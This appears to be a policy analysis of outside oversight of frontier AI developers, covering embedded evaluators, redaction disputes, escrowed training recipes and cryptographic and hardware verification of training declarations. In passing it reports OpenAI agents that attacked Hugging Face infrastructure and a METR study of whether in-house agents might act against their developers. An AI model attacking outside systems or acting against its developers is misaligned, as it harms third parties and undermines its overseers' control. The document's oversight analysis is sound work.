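Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who knew about the private negotiations. They said the companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. The companies and evaluators were discussing whether company employees should watch the evaluators at work, and whether evaluators embedded at one company could work at another at the same time. A third person, who knew about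 earlier dealings, told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can be the same information a company considers crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept the right to review and approve new evaluators' reports during a settling-in period. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports and said it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

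Second-hand accounts of the contracts Reuters saw contradict each other. Stan describes a contract that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes contracts that forbid this.

OpenAI had given outside investigators access before the dispute. In August METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to Radar Digital, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and could read more than a thousand of the agents' logs. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their text after hearing its comments. They said they had omitted nothing relevant to their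 conclusions apart from the exclusions they identified.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company could not simply publish the same material, and gives "compute or training information" as its example of what is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

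On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (RL) run to date, including samples from the model at different stages and records of its behaviour in training. It will therefore see much of what a declaration would put under the RL budget, though it will be looking for misbehaviour. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that this access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September.

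Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the most detailed terms made public. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined.

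### A verdict without its evidence

METR's work at Anthropic has been the hardest test of the terms so far. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

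Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

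METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. A regulator who read only declared compute would therefore have had no reason to expect the acceleration, which presumably came in large part from the recipe.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains that verdict but omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its top-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted that evidence, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

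An earlier METR exercise went differently. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a study of whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers. METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted material mattered to its conclusions. The difference is probably due to the subject studied. An outsider can describe an agent's misbehaviour without explaining how the developer trained it, but evidence that training is getting more efficient is usually the trade secret itself or very close to it.

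The episode also shows that a true statement about a band can mislead readers if it doesn't tell them that the estimate lies close to the band's edge. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

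### Levels of access

Three proposals from 2026 are meant to standardise what each company now negotiates for itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | rely largely on the company's information and judge mainly a particular system | baseline for all frontier developers; the peak of current practice |
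| AAL-2 | see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the whole company | near-term goal for the strongest developers |
| AAL-3 | take still less for granted, across more of the company's systems and processes | not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | rule out significant deception by the company | not yet feasible |

A domestic regulator with legal powers over a developer might manage with AAL-2. A rival state reading a training declaration has to consider deception, so it would want AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to training processes and compute allocation, among other things. A few members of the audit team would read the most sensitive items on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system would summarise them. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes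 a regulator would get the full one.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for external evaluators. Each level combines a type of access to the model with minimal, substantial or comprehensive information about it. That information can cover training data, internal test results, safeguards and how the developer has deployed the model.

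| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | questions and answers only | minimal | minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | some internal signals, such as the probabilities of each token | substantial | significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | everything, including retraining | comprehensive | step-changes, or when the release depends on the result |

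Pairing information with model access makes sense for testing a finished model. Someone who wants to predict capability before the training run ends needs comprehensive training information but doesn't need model access, a combination none of the three levels offers. Companies would also have to give assessors more time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

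The third proposal comes from a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts and had Google's support. It lists seven security risks of giving outsiders access: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that persists after it should have ended. A matrix rates how severe each risk is for six kinds of access, which range from sending queries to seeing training data or compute infrastructure. For each risk, the paper proposes technical, procedural or contractual controls and states whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible.

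The matrix would help a regulator see why it should handle a file on training data differently from a chatbot login. But Hurel and colleagues exclude government regulators from their scope, and they rate only the harm that access could do. A rule-maker would have to weigh that harm against the harm of a wrong prediction, which falls on people who did not take part in the workshops.

### Escrow, step by step

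In all of these schemes, assessors inspect the company and write a report that the company then wants to edit. With escrowed disclosure, the developer and the holder instead agree on the question and the possible answers before anyone reads the file. No frontier developer appears to have deposited a full training recipe on such terms, so the procedure below is a design based on parts of existing arrangements.

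The developer makes two deposits with the escrow holder. Before training, it files its plan: the intended compute, token and parameter counts, RL budget, data shares, and the training recipe as runnable code, including the filtering rules. After training, it files a record of what it actually did. Because the data runs to many terabytes, it can stay with the developer, provided the escrow holder draws its own random sample for tests.

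The developer encrypts the file and splits the key into three shares, any two of which can open it. The developer, the holder and an arbiter, such as a court, keep one share each. The holder cannot open the file alone, but it can do so with the arbiter if the developer refuses. Only two named analysts at the holder read the recipe, on computers with no network connection. They may read it only for the scheduled calculation, when the finished model performs far above the prediction, or when the arbiter orders it. The holder tells the developer whenever it opens the file.

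The holder then answers one question, such as "In which capability band will this model fall?" Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a loose precedent: it builds each assessment around a specific developer claim, which assessors try to verify or refute. The holder publishes the band, its confidence in the band and what it could not check, using sentences from a list that the developer approved before filing anything. This leaves nothing to edit afterwards. Anthropic, OpenAI and their evaluators were arguing about such edits in October.

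The remaining details come out in phases or not at all. Cofone and Strandburg recommend disclosure that varies by stage and audience, and think regulators can ordinarily require training data characteristics and key design parameters without harming innovation. Frontier training was not their subject, and a rival would probably gain more from such facts there. A cautious schedule for a frontier model might be:

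| Field | First public release | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | in a band, when the developer files | exact figure after one year |
| Token and parameter counts | in bands, on the model's release | exact figures after two years |
| RL compute | in a band, on the model's release | exact figure after one year |
| Broad data shares | after two years | no further detail |
| Efficiency multiplier | only through the capability band | tenfold band after two years |
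| Filtering rules, RL tasks, new mechanisms | never | holder destroys its copy |

Models that a company only uses internally have no release date, so the period should start when their training ends. The holder could destroy its copy of the recipe about six months after the final calculation. The developer should have to keep the original for five years, as California already requires for redacted safety reports, so that it can be examined if the model later causes an accident. The holder would keep a digital fingerprint of the original, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

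### A band computed from full fields

Suppose a developer deposits the following, with all numbers invented. The model uses 400 billion parameters on each token, the developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens, and RL takes another $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Total compute is

$$C = 6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{13}) + 2.8 \times 10^{25} = 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The analysts next measure the multiplier. They train three small models with the deposited recipe and three with a public baseline recipe, scaling down the RL stage in proportion, and compare how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same score.

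| Compute of the small run | Measured multiplier |
|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 5.0 |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 5.6 |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 6.3 |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 7.9 (extrapolated) |

The six runs together use about 2% of the full run's compute. With a training budget of $500 million, they would cost around $11 million at the same prices, far more than a chemical inspection.

Suppose a public model with an effective compute of $10^{26}$ FLOP scores 150 on the capabilities index. With Cunningham and colleagues' slope of 6.5, the prediction for the new model is

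$$150 + 6.5 \times \ln\left(\frac{7.9 \times 10^{26}}{10^{26}}\right) \approx 163$$

If the small runs capture half of the variation between recipes that compute alone doesn't explain, the standard error is about 0.45 decades of compute, or 6.7 points. With 20-point bands, the holder would publish "160 to 180, about 70% likely". Nearly all of the remaining 30% probability falls in the band below. An outsider who knew the exact compute but assumed the baseline recipe would have predicted 150 and given the model about a 14% chance of exceeding 160.

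A rival also learns something from the score band. If the exact compute is public, a score between 160 and 180 implies a multiplier between about 5 and 100, so the rival knows that a substantial saving exists but not what it is. A band of only five points, from 160 to 165, would narrow the multiplier to between 5 and 10. Publishing compute only as a tenfold range would widen the multiplier for the 20-point band to between 1.5 and 320. Once the model is on sale, rivals can test it and calculate the multiplier themselves, so the leak matters mainly for internal models and in the months before a release.

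The calculation is least reliable for RL. Forecasts of what RL adds have held up only to about twice the compute of the runs they were based on, and the analysts here extrapolate a hundredfold. A developer could also deposit a worse recipe than the one it uses. The finished model's score is a check on both. If it is more than two standard errors above the prediction, which here means above about 177, the holder reopens the file and the developer has to explain the gap. If the error estimate is right, an honest developer would have to do this about once in 40 filings.

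### What could go wrong

Companies fear that assessors will leave for a rival, or will know too much when they visit one. Charnock and colleagues accept that someone who reviews several companies could unintentionally pass on know-how. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors. The ban on working at two companies at once is harder to apply, since by mid-November METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The ban would have to apply to individuals, and few people can do this work.

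Company observers might deter an assessor from copying a file, but they would also see which files the assessor found suspicious. Escrow largely avoids the need for observers because the analysts work from documents rather than on site. Its drawback is that two people per developer know a whole recipe, whereas an embedded team might know only fragments. Those two would need a paid ban on joining a developer, but two years' pay for two people costs little compared with the small training runs.

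An escrow holder would attract hackers because it keeps several developers' recipes in one place. Some assessors already take precautions against leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, live exercises in deflecting sensitive questions, and animal codenames such as "playful-panda" for unreleased models, which staff use even when both speakers know which model they mean. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's answers. METR also restricts logins to approved devices, streams its logs to an alert system and has its security tested at least once a year.

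These measures would probably stop a skilled amateur. RAND's fourth security level assumes a hundred attackers with a year to work and a state's backing, and nothing METR has published suggests it could withstand them. The better defence is to keep the file readable only while the two analysts need it. If they need it for three weeks before training and three weeks after, thieves have six weeks to steal a readable copy instead of the 260 in a five-year retention period. The rest of the time, the key shares protect the file unless the thieves also break into the developer or the arbiter. Thieves who can break into the developer could steal the information there without attacking the holder.

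According to METR's staff rules, confirming that METR has no access to something can reveal information by exclusion. Similarly, if a holder publishes bands for four developers and says nothing about a fifth, rivals will guess why. The holder should therefore publish on fixed dates and include a standard entry for "no new model filed".

Escrow only partly solves the problem of redaction. A fixed list of answers stops a company from cutting an awkward finding, but readers still get a verdict without evidence, as they did from METR in November. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions helps readers decide how much to trust those conclusions, though it can't restore the missing facts. Giving regulators full reports, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, helps more, provided the regulators have staff who can understand them.

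The public can also judge the holder by its record. If it gives twenty models a 70% chance of falling within their bands, about fourteen should, and anyone can check once the models are on sale. If only eight did, that would suggest the holder is incompetent or captured. Such a record takes years to build, and the public can't check the holder's predictions this way for models that never leave the company, for which an outside verdict matters most.

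Money could also bias a holder. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. An assessor that depends on a company for access still has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Giving the holder a legal right to the file would remove that reason.

None of this produces a holder that both the United States and China would trust. METR lists partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, but "no company involvement" for DeepSeek and Qwen. A Chinese developer would be handing its recipe to an American organisation that works inside its main competitors. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is even less suitable, since Hurel and colleagues report that its mandate now includes looking for security flaws and hidden behaviour in adversaries'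 AI systems. Britain's institute has the experience, having assessed 30 models in two years, but China would see it as part of an American ally's government.

Singapore is a more plausible place to hold the recipes. Its AI Safety Institute has run its own private test questions in a separate evaluation alongside an audit that Google arranged, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). That work is very different from measuring multipliers on deposited recipes. A holder there would have to recruit people who understand frontier training, and most of them have worked for a company in one of the two countries. Both governments could receive the same band at the same time, and each could have a veto over individual analysts, as states do over chemical inspectors, though the vetoes might leave nobody qualified.

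A small country would also have to defend the file against the intelligence services of two large ones, each with a strong reason to read the other's half. Each government could instead keep its side's recipe on its own soil and have the holder's analysts read it there, as the IAEA does with sensitive plant designs. This would remove the single target, but each government would still have to trust that an analyst who had spent three weeks reading its best training methods would never discuss them with the other side. It is hard to see what would persuade either government of that, other than replacing the analyst with a machine.

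## Prototypes that check a declaration without reading it

A machine could replace the analyst if it kept the developer's figures secret and gave out only the agreed answer. Cryptographers and chip makers have tools for each part of this job. The developer first seals its figures so that it cannot change them later, then proves a fact about them without revealing them. Where a proof is not enough, secure hardware computes on the sealed records, and a data centre that both sides trust repeats part of the training to check whether the records are true.

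### Sealing the figures

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The developer publishes a short code calculated from a figure. Nobody can work out the figure from the code, but when the developer later reveals the figure, no other figure will match the code.

The simplest kind uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. The developer hashes the declared figure together with a long random number, which it keeps secret until it opens the envelope. Without the random number, a verifier could hash every possible figure and look for the match. Total compute given to two significant figures, for example, can take only 360 values between $10^{24}$ and $10^{28}$ FLOP.

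Another kind, the Pedersen commitment, lets outsiders do arithmetic on numbers they cannot see. To seal a number $v$, the developer picks a random $r$ and publishes

$$E(v) = g^{v}\,h^{r}$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are public constants in a number system where raising to a power is easy but working out which power someone used is practically impossible. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents, so $E(a) \times E(b)$ is a commitment to $a+b$.

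### One threshold, three sealed figures

The developer in the escrow example has $10^{26}$ FLOP, 30 trillion tokens and an efficiency multiplier of 7.9. Both sides have agreed on the same formula, in which a model with $10^{26}$ FLOP of effective compute scores 150 and each tenfold increase adds about 15 points. The verifier may ask only whether the predicted score exceeds 160.

Effective compute is a product, but commitments can only be added, so the developer commits to the logarithms of its factors. It records each logarithm in thousandths of an order of magnitude so that the values are whole numbers.

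| Sealed figure | Value | Number in the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | $10^{26}$ FLOP | 26,000 |
| Token count | 30 trillion | 13,477 |
| Efficiency multiplier | 7.9 | 898 |

A score of 160 corresponds to an effective compute of about $4.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or 26,668. The verifier multiplies the commitments for compute and multiplier to get a commitment to 26,898, then subtracts the public 26,668 in the same way. The result is a commitment to 230, a number the verifier cannot read.

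The developer now has to show that the hidden number is not negative. It uses a range proof, which proves that a sealed number lies in a given range. The developer writes 230 in binary with twelve digits, 000011100110, and seals each digit separately. A short standard proof shows that every sealed digit is a 0 or a 1 without revealing which. The verifier combines the sealed digits by place value and checks that the total matches the sealed number. Twelve binary digits can only express numbers from 0 to 4,095, so the hidden number is not negative and the predicted score is at least 160. To show that the score lies within a capability band, the developer would give two such proofs, one for each edge.

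Every developer must use twelve binary digits, because the number of digits can itself reveal information about the excess. Eight would have been enough for 230, but the verifier would then have learned that the excess was below 256.

The verifier uses the token count to check the compute figure, not to make the prediction. For this check, the developer must also seal the parameter count, which is 400 billion, or 11,602 in thousandths of a base-10 logarithm. The developer then proves that the logarithms of 6, the parameter count $N$ and the token count $D$ add up to no more than the logarithm of its sealed compute. The sum is 25,857 and the sealed figure is 26,000. Reinforcement learning accounts for the difference.

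All this takes a computer a moment, but its obvious weakness is that the developer chose every number. If the developer had sealed a multiplier of 3 instead of 7.9, the total would have been 26,477. The developer could then have given a valid proof that its model was below the threshold, so someone or something has to measure the multiplier.

### Hardware that computes on sealed inputs

Many modern processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected region whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that an outsider can rely on one because the chip keeps a fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs a report of that fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, a procedure called remote attestation. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*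 (2026) writes the calculation run inside the environment as $r = f(x, s)$, where the program $f$ and input $x$ are public, the input $s$ is secret, and the signed report covers $f$, $x$ and the result $r$.

For a training declaration, $f$ would be a program that both sides had inspected, $x$ the baseline recipe and the threshold, and $s$ the developer's recipe. The program could train the same six small models as the escrow analysts, measure the multiplier and output "above" or "below", so the developer would no longer have to declare a multiplier.

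Attestation, in which a machine establishes what it is running, is quick. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.18 seconds for a system with an Nvidia H200, a data-centre AI chip, roughly 1% longer than the hardware's own attestation. This measurement gives little indication of the overhead of training on thousands of chips in protected mode. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists "training compute stayed below a threshold" among the facts such hardware might prove to a regulator, but rates the approach on AI chips as still needing research and development.

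Trust is the harder problem, because the whole guarantee depends on the manufacturer's key. A Chinese verifier would have to believe that an American chip company had not helped the American government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warned in 2024 that existing AI chips may not withstand a well-resourced state, and MIRI's *Summary* repeated the warning in 2026. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, another MIRI paper, advises researchers to stop prioritising chips that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely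 simple chips.

Cankaya would use two computers, one supplied by each side, in an isolated room at the developer's site. Both receive the same records and do the same calculation, and an answer leaves the room only if their results match. Optical splitters copy everything that leaves, so the developer's government can check that the verifier's machine sent nothing extra. The splitters are little more than fused strands of glass, so inspectors can examine them far more easily than a processor.

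Hardware-enabled guarantees attach a monitor to the AI chip. In FlexHEG, the version the MIRI survey describes, a small secure processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the chip exchanges data with. An enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The survey estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. New silicon designed for verification would take longer. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, estimated in June 2026 that regulators would wait six to ten years for such silicon.

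### Repeating part of the run

Secure hardware can measure the multiplier of whatever recipe the developer supplies, but that might not be the recipe the developer used for the big run. To check, the verifier has to compare the supplied recipe with what the chips did during that run.

The MIRI survey proposes that data centres keep a log of their chips' work. A verifier picks some entries at random and reruns them in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the log is probably accurate, and the verifier can then check that too few chip-hours are left over for a secret run.

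The verifier can check a small sample of the log, for the same reason that chemical inspectors need to visit only some of a site's buildings. If 0.1% of the logged records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, whether the log holds a million records or a trillion. The developer has to seal the log before it learns which records the verifier will choose.

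Re-running requires the developer's code, data and weights, which a sealed check is supposed to protect. Nobody has to read them, but they must enter a machine that the other side helped set up. The MIRI survey calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Cankaya's isolated room is meant to get the same result without moving the records off the developer's site.

Another practical problem is that AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, because rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) re-runs blocks of training inside secure hardware and accepts small numerical differences, which leaves a developer some room to cheat. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose forcing chips to give exactly repeatable results, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips by between 1.6% and 8.2%.

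### What the answers give away

A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit of information. An answer that names one of ten bands conveys at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, and it reaches that maximum only if the verifier thought all ten equally likely beforehand. A verifier who was already 70% sure of one band and put the other 30% on its neighbour would learn 0.9 bits on average.

A verifier can narrow down a value quickly if it can choose each question after seeing the last answer. For example, if it knows only that effective compute lies within a 10,000-fold range, it can repeatedly ask whether the value is above the middle of the remaining range, halving that range with each answer.

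| Threshold questions answered | Remaining range of effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000-fold |
| 2 | 10-fold |
| 4 | 1.8-fold |
| 6 | 1.15-fold |
| 10 | 1.01-fold |

Ten answers reveal the figure to within 1%, and also the multiplier if total compute is public. The two sides should therefore fix the thresholds in the agreement and allow one answer per model. Repeated reports would still slowly leak information, as Daley warned.

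The number of bits revealed also doesn't measure how valuable the information is. The answer to one well-chosen question might have been enough to point rivals toward o1 or the Chinchilla result. A cautious developer should care more about which questions the verifier may ask than about how many bits the answers contain.

The checking machines can leak as well. Cankaya points out that a dishonest computer in the isolated room could give a wrong result so that the two machines disagree and no answer comes out. The missing answer conveys one bit by Cankaya's count, and the two sides would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating. That number would have to be low. A machine that could choose which ten of 1,000 checks to spoil would have about $10^{23}$ possible choices, enough to encode 78 bits. Compressed English takes roughly one bit per letter, so ten faults could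 leak a short sentence, and RAND's specialists thought that some training secrets were about that long.

### How much of this exists

Baker and colleagues' July 2025 framework for a full verification system has six layers, each of which could in principle establish compliance by itself. One layer uses security features inside AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips, one relying on network taps that copy the data passing between chips and the other on sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

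The human layers need the least preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. They are also the only layers in which someone might report that the company had falsified its multiplier. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

The prototypes built since then differ mainly in what the verifier has to trust. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) requires trust in the platform that runs the training. The platform records the datasets, settings and resulting model of each job and signs the record. It accepts only pre-approved types of job so that users cannot add their own code. Because the platform sees everything, it is in effect a software escrow holder. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes similar signed claims about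 data, code and settings but reports no measurements yet. A signature shows who made a claim and which model it belongs to, but the claim can still be false.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, did more to catch a dishonest trainer. Their software takes a fingerprint of the model at every training step, chains the fingerprints together and replays a random 1% of the steps. In tests it caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or swap enough training data to affect the model. However, the verifier must hold the model's starting weights, and the fast version depends on a disguised program that Liu and Sharma assume the trainer cannot tamper with. That assumption may be fair for a researcher inflating a leaderboard score, the case they had in mind, but it is a poor one for a government.

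Mathematical proof requires the least trust but has taken the most computation. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a million steps would take 28 years. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that ordinary proofs of training also reveal the method, because the verifier needs the training algorithm to check them.

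Liang and colleagues need less computation because they prove only the finished model's score. The developer seals the weights, the auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves how well the sealed model predicts it. This score is close to the pretraining error that looked so useful in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments. But the developer has to reveal the model's architecture. Sealing the weights took a little over two minutes per billion parameters on one chip, so a model of 400 billion would take about 15 hours.

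Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to verify a training run while keeping its recipe secret. The developer would seal a full description of the training procedure before starting, devices on the network would record what the chips sent one another, and the auditor would ask for proofs of randomly chosen steps. Each proof would include a running total of FLOP and show that it was still under a declared cap. Both figures would be public, so a rival would learn how much compute was used but not the recipe. The design could also prove that a run included no reinforcement learning, or that a public classifier flagged less than a stated share of the data. The classifier proof comes close to a size band for the data mixture. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) likewise lets a developer reveal coarse counts from sealed records without showing individual examples.

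*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every cable that enters or leaves a data centre and sending the verifier only hashes of the traffic. This would make it hard for a state to send the results of a secret run out over the network, but it would not directly stop the run.

| System | What it checks | Largest scale | Cost | Status |
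|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandendriessche and colleagues | signed record of a job | four-minute jobs on one consumer GPU | 0.4 seconds per job | working prototype |
| Liu and Sharma | training steps match the log | 2 billion parameters, two GPUs | up to 19% more time, 11% more memory | working prototype |
| Liang and colleagues | score of a sealed model | 13 billion parameters, 512 tokens of text | 131 seconds, excluding the sealing | components measured separately |
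| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | pretraining stayed under a FLOP cap | 405 billion parameters, on paper | 2–10% of training cost, estimated | design; proof of concept in about three years |
| Cankaya and colleagues | all traffic in and out | 100,000 chips, on paper | a small team for a few months, for a demonstration | design |

The working prototypes are far below the frontier, and the designs meant for the frontier do not yet run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also leave out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, which together make up much of what the leading developers now do. They consider proving the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the model during training, the riskiest step, and say they would have to rethink the protocol if this step failed.

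A verifier enforcing an outright ban on large training runs does not need to see the recipe. The MIRI survey suggests dividing chips into groups of about 128 with very slow connections between groups, so that they can serve a chatbot but not train a large model. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* similarly looks for a property that ordinary use of a model has and frontier training lacks. Neither approach would help predict the capability of a model trained in a run that the treaty allows.

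### False inputs and ageing formulas

The developer in the worked example could lie about its multiplier because nothing linked the sealed figures to its chips. To close that gap, taps and power records have to show how much computing took place, re-run samples have to show that the sealed recipe produced those records, and secure hardware has to measure the multiplier from the same recipe. If the developer can break any one of these links, the final proof will still be valid but its answer may be wrong. These checks also cover only the data centres that the verifier knows about, so a state could accurately declare one model and train a better one elsewhere.

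The answer also depends on a formula that both sides agreed on in advance. Its ordinary error is large enough that some models predicted to score 155 will exceed 160. The more serious risk is a new method that the formula does not cover. A formula written in 2023 around pretraining compute would have classified the first reasoning models as "below", even though every proof would have been correct. A human analyst reading the recipe might have asked why it included reinforcement learning.

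The program could have a third answer, "unfamiliar method", for any recipe containing steps that are not on an agreed list. Developers at the frontier would probably trigger it all the time, and each time a rival would learn that they had found something new. The two sides could also update the formula and run it again on the old sealed records, which Cankaya counts as an advantage of keeping them. But each new formula could reveal more bits of information about the same model. Both governments would also have to agree to the change, and the one whose developers had invented the new method would have the most reason to refuse.
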